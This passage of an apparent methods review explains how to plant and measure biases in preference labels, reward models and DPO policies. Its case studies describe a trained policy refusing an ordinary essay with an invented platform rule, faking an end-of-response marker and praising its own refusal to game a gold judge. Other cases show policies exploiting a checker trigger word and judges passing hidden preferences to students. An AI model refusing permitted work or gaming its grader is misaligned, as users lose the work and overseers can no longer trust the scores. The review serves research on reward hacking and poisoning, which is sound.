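At $b = 0.405$, the list wins 91.7% of the pairs in which it is better and 16.9% of those in which it is worse, for an average of 54.3%. The label tilt falls to 0.17, although the labeler has not changed. Raising $b$ to about 0.91 would restore the 60% share but would more than double the bias that reaches the reward. A reward model that has correctly learned quality recovers $b$, whatever the overall share.

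Ferrara and colleagues used this formula to build Signed-UltraFeedback. They took existing pairs of answers and ended each answer with a signature whose first name signals a gender and a race. Sixty synthetic labelers, each with its own bias for either attribute, then voted on the pairs, four labelers to a pair. DPO on these votes raised the probability that their smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) signed with a woman's name from 0.5 to 0.96.

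Synthetic votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which makes the reward easier to learn than it would be from the much less regular votes of real labelers. But the experimenter can set the strength of the bias to any value, and can adjust it without changing the answers.

### Flipping real labels

Flipping marks the list answer as the winner in a random share $s$ of the mixed pairs. It keeps the real answers and most of the real judgements. If lists won a fraction $w$ of mixed pairs before flipping, they win $w + s(1-w)$ afterwards. For example, $s = 0.2$ raises their win rate from 50% to 60%.

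The list had already won in half of the selected pairs, so only 10% of the labels on mixed pairs change. Mixed pairs make up 32% of the invented example, so 3.2% of all its labels change. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) likewise changed only 6.56% of labels when they applied a 20% flipping rule for length to real data in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*.

However, no single $b$ describes the resulting labeler. Relabeling can change only pairs that the list had lost, and lists lose most often when they are worse. In the two-point example, relabeling a fifth of the mixed pairs raises the log-odds of picking the list by 0.25 where the list is better and by 1.13 where it is worse. The flips also train the reward model to give quality less weight, so if the final policy is worse, lists may not be the cause.

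### Pairs that differ only in the feature

If two answers are identical except for the feature, their qualities cancel and the log-odds of the vote equal $b$ exactly. Signed-UltraFeedback contains 7,177 pairs, of which 1,462 show the same answer under two names. Votes on these pairs measure the planted bias directly, without a quality score.

These pairs can change a feature with few side effects. Ferrara and colleagues took the DPO-trained model that signed with a woman's name 96% of the time and tried to bring that rate back to 50%. They had the model answer new prompts, made pairs from its answers that differed only in the name, and trained on each pair in both orders with a fixed offset in the loss. The rate averaged 50% over three runs, with a 95% interval of ±7 points, while answer length and judged quality barely changed. They needed a calibration step because the theoretical offset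 had covered only about two thirds of the distance in log-odds.

A signature is an unusually convenient feature because anyone can swap a name without changing the rest of the text. It is harder to turn a paragraph into a list without changing anything else. Pairs that differ only in the signature are also unrealistic, since two independent answers to a prompt almost never match word for word, and a dataset with many such pairs makes the feature very easy for a reward model to learn.

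### A model judge with a bias

Language models now supply many preference labels, so the most realistic biased labeler may be another language model. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a system prompt saying that it loves a certain animal. A second copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model wrote five sequences for each prompt, all containing only numbers. The judge computed how much more probable each sequence was under the animal prompt than under a neutral one. The highest-scoring sequence became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. DPO on these labels moved the student's stated favorite toward the judge's animal, clearly for cats and lions but only weakly for pandas.

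Subtracting the neutral score strongly concentrates the bias in the reward. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained students with GRPO on a judge's full score, and estimated that subtracting a neutral judge's score would have removed 96–99.6% of the judges' effect. Transfer was less consistent in their experiments, appearing in 17 of 46 usable combinations of student, judge, kind of text and pair of animals at a 5% false-discovery rate.

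Their experiments also show that a prompt gives poor control over the strength of the bias. Changing "You love" to "You hate" left much of the bias in place instead of reversing it, apparently because naming the animal affects the scores more than the stated attitude does. When the students wrote invented words, the judges gave higher scores to strings that shared letters with the name of the animal in their prompt. When the students wrote numbers, the judges gave higher scores to larger or smaller ones depending on the animal. An experimenter who only asked the judge whether it likes elephants would have missed these effects.

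Fine-tuning the judge has a similar problem. Kim and Choi trained some judges on comparisons that named both animals in the same words, with only the preference reversed. These judges showed the preference on new comparisons, but in their scores of the students' texts it was only a quarter to two fifths as strong as with the original judges. In three settings they did not reproduce the earlier transfer. Researchers therefore need to measure a judge's bias in its labels for the answers that will be used in training, because a bias that appears on other comparisons may be much weaker there.

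### A gold labeler

The biased-labeler formula needs a quality score, and human ratings are expensive. Gold-labeler designs instead use a scorer, usually a large model, whose scores count as the truth. Smaller models learn to predict its labels, policies train against the smaller models, and the gold scorer evaluates the trained policies. Any gap between the gold scores and the smaller models' scores is an error that arose during training.

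*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the design. A 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project served as the gold standard and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters were trained on these labels. As a policy was optimized against a proxy, its score from the gold model first rose and then fell. Policies got better gold scores when the proxy was larger or trained on more data.

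Gao and colleagues always marked the answer with the higher gold score as the winner. This makes a pair with a tiny difference look as decisive as one with a huge difference, so they had to rescale the proxies' scores afterward. The rule is also awkward for planting a bias, because a bonus of 0.405 decides every pair of equal quality in favor of the list but changes nothing when the qualities are two points apart. Drawing each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability gives the bonus a graded effect.

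The amount of randomness this adds depends on the scale of the gold scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 300,000 pairs, using both kinds of label. Sampling changed 33.6% of the labels. If every pair had the same gap in gold score, that gap would be about 0.68 points, so a $b$ of 0.405 would be a large bonus. It would be negligible with a gold model whose scores were spread ten times as widely. Experimenters therefore need to rescale $b$ when they switch to a scorer with a different scale.

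Human labelers disagree with each other and with themselves, and a simulated labeler that leaves this out can change the outcome of training. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulated a pool of crowdworkers with 13 annotators, made from commercial language models and different prompts, and then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Training on these labels reproduced the rise and fall in model quality seen with human labels. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but its labels were so consistent that the fall never appeared. Best-of-1024 sampling also looked far better than it was with human data.

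In a gold design, the experimenter plants a bias by adding $b$ to the gold score of every list answer when making the labels, but not when grading the policy. The planted bias is then known exactly. But the gold scorer may have other biases, and these count as quality in this design. For example, AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators preferred longer answers, as its crowdworkers did.

### Reasoning judges and the gold judge's weaknesses

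*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how far such a preference can carry over into trained models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored answers from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 training examples. The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

Some of these judges learned to output a score directly. Others learned to reason before scoring, first by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning and then through GRPO, with a reward that fell as the squared error of the score grew. Three small chat models then trained against the judges for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge graded the chat models' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

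Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges reached the maximum score from their judge, but their gold scores eventually collapsed. A larger judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the collapse, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

With reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Reasoning judges with 1.7 billion parameters only made the collapse milder. By the design's standard, the larger reasoning judges had solved the problem.

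In one answer that Liu and colleagues read, a policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B refused to write a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, citing an invented platform rule against writing text. It then wrote a false end-of-response marker and added a note praising the refusal as correct. The gold judge gave this answer a 9. All 100 answers that they inspected from this policy used the same strategy, and rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against it did not help. The policy also won about 90% of its comparisons in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

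Further runs suggest that imitating the gold judge's reasoning makes the important difference. Policies trained with two reasoning judges that had learned through GRPO alone collapsed as usual. One of these judges, with 4 billion parameters, agreed with the gold judge almost as well as its counterpart that had imitated the reasoning (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). A non-reasoning judge given scoring guidelines written by the gold judge reached 89.7, slightly above the best reasoning judge, but its policies also collapsed. Judges trained on shorter reasoning generally gave worse results. Reasoning and non-reasoning judges differed in the same way when they compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time.

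A plausible explanation is that the reasoning judges learned the gold judge's blind spots along with its standards, and the policies learned to exploit them. The experiment doesn't prove this, since imitation may have improved the judges in other ways too. But nobody had planted the gold judge's tendency to reward invented rules, and the gold score could not reveal this bias because the bias inflated the score. For this reason, someone should read the answers in any experiment that relies on a gold judge.

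### Checking the dose

The nominal dose is what the experimenter sets, such as a value of $b$, a share of pairs to relabel or a sentence in a prompt. The effective dose is how much the training labels change.

With a formula labeler, one can measure the effective dose by labeling the same pairs twice, once with $b = 0$ and once with the planted value. If both passes use the same random number for each pair, the bias causes every change in the labels. At equal quality and $b = 0.405$, the labels of 10% of the mixed pairs change. With fresh random numbers in the second pass, about half would differ, nearly all of them by chance.

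A logistic regression of the choices on the quality difference and the feature difference should also return a coefficient close to $b$ for the feature difference. In the invented example with 10,000 pairs, about 3,200 would be mixed. If the two responses in each mixed pair had equal quality, the standard error would be roughly 0.036, which is small enough to catch a coding mistake.

Disagreement among labelers can make their pooled bias smaller than their average bias. In Signed-UltraFeedback, Ferrara and colleagues aimed for an average bias near 1.0 toward names coded as black, and the sixty random draws came out at 1.13. But on pairs that differed only in the name, the favored name won with log-odds of 0.70, because a third of the labelers leaned the other way. For example, if two thirds of a pool have a bias of 2 and one third have a bias of −1, the average bias is 1, but the pool picks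 the feature 68% of the time, for log-odds of 0.74. The policy is trained on votes that don't identify the labeler, so it receives the pooled bias.

Random noise has a similar effect. Flipping a quarter of all labels, as AlpacaFarm does, would turn the invented labeler's 60% into 55% and halve the label tilt to 0.20. An experimenter who wants realistic noise and a final share of 60% needs to start from 70%, which requires a $b$ of 0.85 when quality is equal.

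### Ways to spoil the experiment

A feature correlated with quality will spread even if the planted bias is zero. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), the preference labels favored the biased answers from the standard version of a model. In a condition where the same model's biased answers were no longer the better ones, the labels favored the unbiased answers, 9.21% to 5.74%. Assigning the feature at random, as one can with signatures, removes the correlation. Otherwise the experimenter needs quality scores accurate enough to adjust for it.

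Rewriting an answer to add one feature may change others. A paragraph turned into a list tends to get shorter and lose its connecting words, so a bonus meant for lists also rewards brevity. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a second model to discard rewritten pairs in which the better answer had become the worse one. However, a rewrite can pass that test and still change the answer's length.

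Rare features produce too few mixed pairs. A start policy that uses lists in 1% of its answers produces about 200 mixed pairs in 10,000, so a true share of 60% could easily be measured as 53% or 67%. Very common features also produce few mixed pairs. In *Alignment Tampering*, most new pairs had the bias on both sides once repeated training had pushed the bias rate close to 1. Ferrara and colleagues avoided both extremes for their smaller model by randomizing the signatures in the data for the start policy. Adding artificial pairs can also fix the shortage in the labels, but it helps less with online training, where the reward model can only reward lists that the policy writes.

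If the dose is too large, the labels carry almost no information about which answer is better. In the table above, a labeler with $b = 5$ picks the better answer in just 52% of the pairs that differ by two points. The policy may saturate at much smaller doses. At $\beta = 0.1$, the log-odds identity gives the invented policy a list rate above 99.9% for both $b = 1$ and $b = 2$, so no measurement of the policy could distinguish these doses. A change in either direction would be easiest to see at a final list rate of 50%, which requires a $b$ of about 0.14. At that dose, the labeler would pick the list in only 53.5% of mixed pairs of equal quality.

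## Measuring the bias in the labels and in the reward model

An experimenter who plants a bias of 0.405 still needs to measure how much of it the labels contain and how much the reward model learned. Both measurements need to use the same pairs and the same units. Otherwise, a reward model that has learned its labeler's preferences exactly can look several times as biased as the labeler.

### Scoring the feature

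A program has to score each answer for features such as length or the use of a list. For some features, counting is enough. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts line breaks to get the number of paragraphs. Other features need a judge. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) counts tokens for length but uses GPT-4o to judge whether an answer is formatted as a list or contains jargon. Its prompt for lists also asks whether the user wanted one, so one can set aside the user requests for which a list is the right format.

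Some features are easier to judge by comparing two answers than by scoring each one separately. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 decide, for example, which of two answers was more truthful, or whether they were about equal. This gives the pair a feature difference of +1, −1 or 0.

Scoring errors make the bias look smaller than it is. If a list detector misjudges one answer in ten at random, almost a third of the pairs that look mixed aren't. The invented labeler's measured rate then falls from 60% to about 57%, and the measured label tilt falls from 0.405 to 0.27. Someone should therefore check a sample of the scores by hand, and the same detector should score the pairs for both the labels and the reward model.

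### Counting mixed pairs

The simplest measurement is a two-by-two table of whether the chosen answer has the feature and whether the rejected answer has it. The label tilt compares the two cells that contain the mixed pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues made such tables for 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a preference dataset that developers have used to train many open reward models. When only one answer was structured as a list, the labelers chose it 65.5% of the time, a tilt of 0.64. When only one answer used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, a tilt of 0.18. These tilts are associations, so they may reflect differences in quality as well as bias.

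A dataset can also have too few mixed pairs to reveal a preference. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) call the features that vary within pairs a dataset's "measurable preferences" and show that they depend on where the answers come from. In the PRISM dataset, 21 models wrote the answers, which differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to respond. In the Community Alignment dataset, one model wrote four answers to each prompt with instructions to express diverse values, and these answers differ more in content. An experimenter can check for such variation before paying for any labels.

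Length doesn't divide neatly into yes and no, so researchers often report a point-biserial correlation. This is the ordinary correlation between a yes-or-no variable (whether the first answer won) and a numerical one (the first answer's feature score minus the second's). For a yes-or-no feature, with the answers in random order, it reduces to

$$r = (2q - 1)\sqrt{m}$$

where $q$ is the share of mixed pairs that the feature wins and $m$ is the share of all pairs that are mixed. The invented labeler has $q = 0.6$. Its correlation is 0.20 if every pair is mixed but only 0.11 in the original example, where 32% are. The labeler is the same in both cases, so correlations from two datasets aren't comparable unless their shares of mixed pairs are similar.

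### Getting a comparable number from the reward model

Comparing a reward model with a labeler by counting the higher-reward answer as the model's choice discards the size of the difference in reward. The reward model also ranks the same two answers the same way every time, whereas a labeler who slightly favors lists will often pick the one without a list.

Suppose that a reward model has learned the invented labeler's preferences perfectly. Suppose also that quality differences within mixed pairs follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points in ordinary pairs and 0.5 points in pairs whose two answers are rewrites of the same text:

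| Mixed pairs | Labeler picks the list | Reward model scores the list higher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% ($r = 0.12$) | 58% ($r = 0.16$) |
| Rewritten | 59% ($r = 0.19$) | 79% ($r = 0.58$) |

In the rewritten pairs, the two answers are so similar in quality that a bonus of 0.405 usually determines the ranking. The reward model's correlation is three times the labeler's even though the reward model has not amplified the bias.

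One remedy is to sample the reward model's choices at random, with the list answer winning each pair with probability $\sigma(r_{\text{list}} - r_{\text{other}})$, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The experimenter can analyze these simulated choices with the same table, correlation or regression as the real labels, and in this example they would reproduce the labeler's column. If the developers have rescaled the rewards, the experimenter must first find the multiplier that makes the reward differences best predict held-out labels. The experimenter should also use pairs that the reward model has not trained on, since it may have memorized its training pairs.

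With rewritten pairs, one can also simply average the reward differences. In the example the average is 0.405, the bias the experimenter planted.

### Regression with other features as controls

A logistic regression tries to separate a feature from whatever accompanies it. It models the log-odds that answer A beats answer B as a weighted sum of their feature differences:

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \alpha_1\,\Delta f_1 + \alpha_2\,\Delta f_2 + \dots$$

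The weight on lists estimates the tilt that would remain if the two answers matched on every other feature in the sum.

Sharma and colleagues used this method to test whether human labels encourage sycophancy. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset, and had GPT-4 compare the answers on 24 features, including truthfulness, humor and agreement with the user's stated beliefs. Their regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data predicted about 72% correctly, so the features captured most of what was predictable.

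With everything else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although authoritativeness was sometimes more predictive when the researchers varied the analysis. They repeated the fit six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and removed features one by one to see how much the other weights moved. Removing a known feature is a sensible test for hidden causes, but it can't rule out a hidden feature that affects choices more than any of the 24 known ones.

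Their regression also started from a strong assumption that all the weights are close to zero, and they tuned its strength for predictive accuracy. The assumption has little effect on how features rank, but it shrinks the estimated weights. For a feature that differs in a third of 15,000 pairs, it pulls the estimate toward zero by roughly 0.08, a fifth of the invented labeler's bias. An experimenter who wants to recover the size of a planted bias should use a much weaker assumption.

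The controls can mislead in two ways. If list answers are half a point better and the quality score is noisy, the regression attributes some of that half point to lists. When noise makes up half of the score's variance among comparable pairs, the estimated weight on lists is about 0.65 instead of 0.405. A control can also absorb the effect being measured. One of the 24 features was how "structured" an answer is. If labelers like lists because lists look organized, controlling for that feature makes the bias toward lists look smaller than it is.

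Sharma and colleagues chose their features in advance, with Claude 2 suggesting candidates. Later methods find features in the data. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues, 2025) compresses a set of preferences into a short list of written principles. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to propose yes-or-no features and keeps the ones that best help a language model reconstruct the texts. Preference models built on these features did at least as well as those built on expert-written features.

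Movva and colleagues used embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent texts. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks its input into a few active features, on the difference between the two answers' embeddings. A language model then described each feature in words, and the researchers discarded descriptions that failed to predict when the feature was active. They then regressed the labels on each feature, controlling for the difference in length between the answers. With an average of four active features per pair, they achieved about two thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing.

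Labelers in the same pool can prefer different formatting, so it is risky to treat the pool as one person. In LMArena, where members of the public compare chatbots, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points. Community Alignment's annotators also preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but they disagreed about this more than about any other feature, and an estimated 18% leaned toward paragraphs.

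Length was the only control, so a feature's estimated effect still includes the effects of everything else that accompanies it. For example, answers that emphasized sustainability lost heavily in Community Alignment, apparently because sustainability had little to do with the questions. Movva and colleagues note that their features may not cause the choices, but that a model can still learn them.

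### Rewriting both answers

Comparing answers that differ only in the feature directly tests whether the feature affects the label or the reward. But when a language model rewrites an answer to add a list, it also tends to correct spelling and smooth the style, so comparing the original with the rewrite measures the combined effect of the list and the other edits.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, solve much of this problem by rewriting twice. For an answer $y$ that already has a list, the rewriter removes the list and then puts one back:

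$$\delta = r\big(\text{add}(\text{remove}(y))\big) - r\big(\text{remove}(y)\big)$$

For an answer without a list, it adds one and then removes it:

$$\delta = r\big(\text{add}(y)\big) - r\big(\text{remove}(\text{add}(y))\big)$$

The original supplies the content but isn't one of the two answers compared. Both of those answers have been through the rewriter, so the corrections it usually makes affect both scores and cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

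Reber and colleagues tested this with a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did. One such review, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. But GPT-4o's second rewrite, which started with a vowel again, had no typos and also scored −5.6, so the double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, was zero. Across the dataset, adding more typos moved the single-rewrite estimate further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

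Their proof that the method gives the right answer on average relies on two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must be the same with and without the feature. Lists may well violate the first assumption. If the rewriter shortens the text when it makes a list and expands it when it returns to prose, every pair also differs in length, and rewriting twice doesn't help. An experimenter can detect this particular problem by comparing the lengths of the two rewrites. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) handles side effects by training a separate component to capture the changes that all its rewrites share. That component might also miss a change that occurs in only one direction.

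RATE gives separate averages for answers that originally had the feature and answers that didn't. The two averages can differ because the start policy may have used lists mainly where they suit the content. The overall estimate weights each average by how common that kind of answer is, so the weights for the invented start policy are 20% and 80%.

Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models and estimated a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers implied. They suggest that the reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons.

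Other tests hold the content fixed in different ways. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) takes pairs of answers that a reward model has already ranked and changes the length of one answer while keeping its meaning. It flags a pair as biased if the ranking flips in more than half of these trials. This shows whether the bias changes actual rankings, but it compares a rewritten answer with an original, so other effects of the rewriting can also cause flips. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether a reward model scores a wrong answer above a correct one because of their lengths. It uses grade-school math problems because their solutions can become much wordier and remain correct.

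Reber and colleagues designed RATE for reward models, but a labeler can judge the same rewritten pairs. With a planted labeler, this only requires running the formula or the judge again. The average log-odds of the labeler's choices can then be compared directly with the average reward difference.

### People and reward models on the same pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues made this comparison with human judges for five features: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 queries, rewrote its answers to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote those versions to remove it, following RATE. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork collection, scored the same pairs.

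Across the five features, the mean correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was −0.12 for the human judgements and +0.36 for the reward model. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions, while the reward model scored them higher. The reward models favored the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. The reward models also favored the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people did so about as often, so the experiment gives little sign that the reward models were more biased toward lists than people were.

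The size of the +0.36 is hard to interpret, because Bharadwaj and colleagues counted the higher-scoring answer as the reward model's choice. As the invented example showed, this can triple a correlation. It rarely reverses one, however, so the difference in sign is better evidence of a real discrepancy than the difference in size. (Taking the majority of three votes also sharpens the human figure, but less. A 60% preference becomes 65%.)

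The human judgements were also noisy, particularly for length. Agreement among the judges on the length pairs was 71.9%, counting a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people flipping coins would average 75%, although the option of declaring a tie lowers that figure somewhat. With only 100 pairs per feature, a percentage near 50 has a margin of error of about ten points. The appendix also prints the instruction for removing sycophancy in place of the one for removing structure, presumably by mistake, so readers can't check how GPT-4o removed the lists.

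### Why the training-data correlation is not the right comparison

Bharadwaj and colleagues report a third correlation, between each feature and the human labels in the 2,500 training pairs. A reader might interpret the difference between this correlation and the reward model's +0.36 as amplification, since the first describes the reward model's training data and the second describes its output.

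But the two numbers come from different pairs. In the training data, many pairs don't differ in the feature, and when they do, the answer with the list may also be better or worse in other ways. The rewritten pairs are all supposed to differ in the feature and little else. The invented labeler's correlation over all its ordinary pairs, 32% of which are mixed, is only about 0.07. A reward model that has learned the labeler's preferences perfectly has a correlation of 0.58 on the rewritten pairs if the answer with the higher score always wins. The method alone produces this apparent eightfold amplification.

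The human judgements on the rewritten pairs and the reward model's scores cover the same pairs, but the judges were not the labelers who produced the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited new judges for four of the features and judged the vagueness pairs themselves. If the original labelers liked jargon more than these judges did, a reward model could learn the labelers' taste accurately and still disagree with the judges. The two groups may have had different tastes, since the human correlation for jargon was lower on the rewritten pairs than in the training data, while the one for structure was substantially higher. The researchers suggest that people notice a feature more when it is isolated, which may also be true.

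For a fair comparison, either the reward model must score held-out pairs from the training source, or the original labelers must judge the rewritten pairs. The original labelers of a public dataset are usually unavailable. A planted labeler has another practical advantage here, because it can judge new pairs at any time.

### DPO's implicit reward

DPO has no separate reward model, so one tests the policy's implicit reward instead, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy. To find the gap in implicit reward between an answer with the feature and one without it, one sums each answer's token log-probabilities under both policies, computes the two rewards, and subtracts. If $\beta$ is set to its training value, the gap is in log-odds, like the label tilt.

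The start policy has to be the reference model that the developers used in training. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, includes a test in which a similar but incorrect reference model reduced the accuracy of DPO models to about chance. Developers don't always document which reference model they used.

The implicit reward is also sensitive to wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained ordinary and implicit reward models on the same data, starting from the same six language models. The ordinary ones were more robust when the test answers were paraphrased or translated. Their analysis suggests this is because training that raises the implicit reward of one answer may not raise, and may even lower, the reward of a differently worded answer with the same meaning. Rewritten pairs consist entirely of new wording,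 so if they show no gap, the policy may have no bias toward lists, or its bias may not extend to the rewriter's phrasing. The regression is therefore also worth running on the start policy's own answers.

Length needs particular care because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an argument by Lu and colleagues that this sum grows with the length of the answer, regardless of the labels. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) found little or no correlation between length and implicit reward on the preference data, but length explained 30–46% of the variance in implicit reward on the trained policy's own answers. A test on the preference data alone would have missed the problem. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the implicit reward was used to label data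 for a new round of training, and the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. A length penalty reduced the difference to −21 characters.

An experimenter can also train an ordinary reward model on the same labels and test that instead. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that such models consistently outperform the implicit reward, so measurements made on them may be more reliable. But those measurements show what a reward model would learn from the labels, which isn't necessarily what DPO learned.

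A policy can have a large implicit reward for lists and still rarely write them. Razin and colleagues trained a model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Its implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of new test pairs, yet the model never generated a correct route. An answer whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand gains a lot of implicit reward but is still very rare.

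## Choosing the comparison runs

After measuring the bias in the labels, the experimenter has to find out how much of the policy shift it caused. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the bias from other causes, so the experimenter trains several models under conditions, called arms, that differ in one respect at a time.

| Arm | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Start policy, with no preference training | The model already used the feature this often |
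| Unbiased labeler | The same training would have changed the feature without the bias |
| Biased labeler at several doses | Something other than the bias happened to change in one run |
| Labeler with the opposite bias | Any disturbance of the labels makes the feature more common |
| Random labels | Training changes the feature even when the labels carry no information |
| Imitation baseline (supervised learning on the chosen answers) | Copying the chosen answers accounts for the whole shift |
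| Second start policy, trained on the same labels | The result depends on one model's habits |

### Changing only the labeler's bias

The unbiased labeler is the most useful comparison. With a formula labeler, the experimenter sets $b$ to zero and labels the same pairs with the same random numbers. Training on these labels still includes every other influence on the rate of lists, such as a link between lists and quality. Suppose these influences together add an amount $d$ to the policy's log-odds of writing a list. The log-odds identity then becomes

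$$\log \frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log \frac{p}{1-p} + d + \frac{b}{\beta}$$

where $p'$ is the rate after training. With $d = 0.3$ and $\beta = 1$, the invented policy goes from 20% to 25.2% under the unbiased labeler and to 33.6% under the labeler with $b = 0.405$. A before-and-after comparison would attribute 13.6 points to the labeler's bias, although 5.2 of them would have appeared anyway.

A labeler with $b = -0.405$ dislikes lists as strongly as the first one likes them, yet the policy trained on its labels ends at 18.4%, barely below the start. In log-odds, half the distance between the two arms is 0.405, which is the effect of the labeler's bias. Their midpoint is 0.3 above the start policy, which is the effect of the cause common to both arms.

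Both calculations assume that $d$ is the same in every arm, but it may differ in online training because the policies soon write different answers. Reversing a bias can also be difficult. Kim and Choi's prompted judges kept much of their bias when "love" became "hate", so the experimenter needs to check a supposedly opposite judge's labels before relying on them.

Several doses give stronger evidence than one, because an unrelated cause is unlikely to vary with the dose. The doses should keep the policy away from 0% and 100%. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $d = 0$, values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for $b$ would take the invented policy to about 40%, 65% and 83%, which are evenly spaced in log-odds. In real training, the effect may instead appear only above some threshold. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, describes an experiment by Egashira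 and colleagues in which a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. Finding no effect at a low dose is therefore weak evidence that a higher dose would have none.

A large dose also makes the labels less accurate. In the earlier example with quality differences of two points, raising $b$ from 0 to 2 reduces accuracy as much as flipping about 18% of the unbiased labeler's choices at random, but random flips don't favor lists. An extra arm with such flips is worthwhile if the experimenter wants to attribute a drop in quality to the bias itself. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors mostly slow learning, but tolerance varies, and one Llama model collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped.

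### Copying the chosen answers

The earlier formula predicts how often the imitation baseline will produce lists, but training the baseline also shows how imperfectly a network learns from the chosen answers. Fine-tuning another copy of the start policy on answers picked at random from the same pairs would measure the side effects of supervised training itself.

The gap between imitation and preference training can vary widely from one feature to another. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes teaching a model new words for properties of its answers, with either a preference loss or plain likelihood training. The measured increase in long text was 37% with the preference loss and 4% with plain likelihood. For flattery, the increases were 103% and 65%. For short text the two methods were about equal, and for wrong answers plain likelihood had the larger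 effect. Training changed only the numerical representations of the new words, so the effect sizes may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning. But the variation is a good reason to run the baseline for the feature under study, even if someone has already run it for another.

### What random labels control for

With DPO, theory predicts what random labels should do. Let $u$ be the difference in implicit reward between the two answers in a pair. If a fair coin decides the label, the expected loss on that pair is

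$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(u) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-u)$$

The expected loss is smallest at $u = 0$. The start policy has $u = 0$ on every pair, so it would already be optimal with unlimited data. In a finite dataset, each pair has one label, which the network can memorize. Any change in the rate of lists during training therefore comes from memorization or the optimizer.

*Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) includes a related control, a DPO arm trained on randomly constructed pairs. Over three runs, 10.2% of the claims in that arm's summaries were unsupported, as measured by GPT-4o, compared with 7.4% for the arm trained on the intended pairs. DPO training alone therefore does not explain the lower rate.

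Random labels are less neutral when they are used to train a reward model first. That model is a fixed function of the text, so an accidental preference for lists would apply to every answer the policy writes. In the invented dataset of 10,000 pairs, the accidental reward gap would have a standard error of about 0.035. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of one standard error would move the policy's rate of writing lists from 20% to 26% or 15%, depending on the gap's sign. The experimenter therefore needs several independent draws of random labels.

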